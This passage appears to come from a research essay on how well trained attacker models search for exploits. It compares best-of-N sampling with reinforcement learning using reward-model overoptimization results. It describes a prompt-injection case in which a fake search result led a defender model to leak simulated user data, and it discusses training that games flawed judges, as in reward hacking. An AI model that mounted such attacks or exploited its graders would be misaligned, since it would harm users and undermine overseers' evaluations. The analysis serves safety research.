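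The attacks that Wallace and colleagues report from GPT-Red are a less certain example. In one, GPT-Red wrote a fake search result that imitated the defender's own reasoning and cited a policy that doesn't exist. The defender then referred to this reasoning as its own and ran a command that leaked simulated user data. The attack is elaborate, but that doesn't show that training was needed to find it. If an untrained model would write something similar once in a few thousand tries, best-of-N sampling could have found it too.

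How far a trained attacker can search therefore depends on its reward as much as on its weights. An attacker trained with pass-or-fail rewards on one hard target can't get far beyond what its starting model writes. Nobody knows how far the same attacker could get with graded rewards or a series of targets.

### Best-of-N against reinforcement learning on a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared sampling and reinforcement learning on the same objective, outside red teaming. It studied what happens when developers optimise a language model too hard against an imperfect reward model. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the "gold" score. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with three million to three billion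 parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised the proxy score with either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

Both methods raised the gold score at first and then lowered it. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the gold scores followed two different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

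The coefficients depend on the proxy, and $\beta$ here is unrelated to the KL penalty. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha'/\beta' - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. If the curves hold that far out, reinforcement learning loses its gains more gradually. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N curve to data with $N$ up to 1,000, then checked its predictions with $N$ up to 60,000.

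The distances themselves grew at very different rates. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is about 5.9 for 1,000 draws and 10 for 60,000. Each further unit takes about 2.7 times as many draws. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so twice as many steps gave about four times the divergence and took the model about twice as far. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-N sampling always searches close to the starting model, while each step of reinforcement learning continues from the model that the previous step produced. This is the mechanism that lets an attacker move in stages.

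Distance is a poor measure of progress, though, because a model can move far in directions unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. The researchers therefore recommend against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. At equal proxy scores, the methods' curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, and later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-N.

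This is modest evidence that training weights is the stronger search. The higher peak means reinforcement learning found better replies, by the gold score, before it began to exploit the proxy. But the comparison wasn't at equal compute, and the models were from the GPT-3 family, which is several generations old.

Best-of-N sampling lowered the gold score without changing any weights, because it chose replies that the proxy overrated. A search can therefore exploit a flawed judge without training, by picking the reply with the highest score.

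*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold score, the formula had half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the gold rewards of possible replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a KL budget of $K$ and $M$ comparisons between replies, the gain over the starting model satisfies

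$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of replies relevant to a given prompt. While the KL budget is the tighter limit, a divergence of 2 allows a gain of at most $2\sigma$, and doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. The data limit rises even more slowly. If $p = 1$, it is $4.7\sigma$ for 30,000 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ for 300,000.

They tested the data limit by training proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best gain grew with the square root of $\log M$ for both best-of-N sampling and the ideal policy under a KL penalty. However, they approximated that ideal policy by reweighting 8,192 replies already sampled from the starting model. Neither method could produce a reply outside that sample, so their agreement doesn't show whether real training would go further.

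The bound applies only partly to a trained attacker. It assumes that rewards are normally distributed, which makes extremely high rewards very rare, so it doesn't account for a bizarre prompt that works far better than any similar prompt. Its data limit also assumes a fixed set of comparisons, while an attacker collects new results from the target and the judge throughout training.

### Does the starting model bound the attacker?

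On one view, trained attackers are weak searchers because they mainly make their starting model's existing ideas more common. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* supports this view in theory, since the starting model acts as a prior that the reward only reweights. Gao and colleagues suggest the same explanation for why a six-billion-parameter policy and a 1.2-billion-parameter one reached their highest gold score at almost the same divergence. They hypothesize that the larger model may have started with a better prior, but they tested only two sizes.

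The theory describes the best policy under a penalty on divergence from the starting model, but many trained attackers have a weak penalty or none. RL-Hammer dropped it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score achievable at a given divergence.

The failures of untrained models on hard targets fit this view better than the theory does. PISmith failed completely against GPT-5.6 Luna, as a bounded search would. Yet the attacker trained in stages broke Luna in most test cases. The starting model limited where training could begin, and a suitable intermediate target moved that limit. GPT-Red also succeeded on scenarios where GPT-5.5 had stalled, which is weak evidence for the same conclusion.

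### Training against one opponent

Research on game-playing agents points the other way. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the researcher Adam Gleave described training an agent to beat one particular opponent instead of to play well in general. This was often fairly easy, and the winning agent's behavior could look silly but exploit a flaw in the opponent.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a 2022 case in which researchers trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo. Training the adversary took less than 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version in 97% of games. It also worked against two other Go programs, and against KataGo when the program searched up to 10 million steps before a move. The researchers chose Go because they expected Go programs, which mainly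 learn to resist an opponent, to be unusually hard to exploit.

On this view, training weights is a strong search because it can concentrate on one weakness until it wins nearly every time. Diversity collapse in trained red-teaming models is then a sign that training worked, if the reward is only for successful attacks. The Go result shows that an adversary with trained weights can find a strange and reliable exploit, but not that training beats direct search, since the essay's comparison is with the compute used to train KataGo, not with a search over moves. An adversary that plays Go also doesn't start from a model of human text, which would favour ordinary-looking behaviour.

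*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay from FAR.AI, applies the result to how developers align AI systems. Many proposals train a main system with the help of other models, such as a reward model or an automated overseer. If these helpers have exploitable flaws, the main system may learn to exploit them, depending on its ability and incentive to do so. The essay counts even a simple training algorithm as a possible adversary. It rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, because the training objective is to raise the score that model gives. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitation learning, because copying examples gives the system little reason to fool anything, and for automated red-teaming tools used only for checking. The essay acknowledges that these ratings are subjective.

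### From attackers to ordinary training

Even so, an attacker may be a poor model of ordinary training. Developers reward an attacker for making the target fail, whereas they reward an assistant for replies that score well, and most high-scoring replies are good. Bukharin and colleagues found that training on a reward model's score alone seldom produced bad replies with high scores, which supports this objection.

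Some alignment researchers make a related argument about agent design. An agent that searches all possible plans for the one its grader rates highest will look for inputs that fool the grader. These researchers consider this a flaw in the design, not an unavoidable part of alignment, because an agent can pursue a goal without trying to maximise a grader's output. Searching for the highest rating also wastes effort, because the agent has to defend its grader against its own search.

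Gao and colleagues' results show why the objection goes only so far. Their reinforcement learning runs had no reward for fooling the proxy, and the gold score still fell. Ordinary noise can't explain a fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected gold score of a reply with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is then

$$\hat{x}\;\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

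With equal variances, a proxy score of 4 predicts a gold score of 2. As the proxy score rises, the predicted gold score rises more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed decline in the gold score mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

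So ordinary training does exploit its judge, but in these experiments it did so by pushing an ordinary feature too far. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to be capable of manipulating the proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that are. In a more extreme case, Zhao and colleagues' training run collapsed onto empty opening phrases. Training could easily find a string that fools the judge, though no one had asked for one, because the string was short, easy to write by chance and reliably rewarded.

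*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies agents that learn inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the effects of their actions. It proves that exploitation is inevitable once the set of possible policies is rich enough. It also gives conditions that rule out exploitation under a looser definition, which tolerates some errors, and describes small and rare errors as unlikely to matter for safety in practice. The proof concerns which policies are possible, but training from a language model visits only the policies that its rewards lead it to. Even if every reward model has a flaw, a particular training run may therefore never find it.
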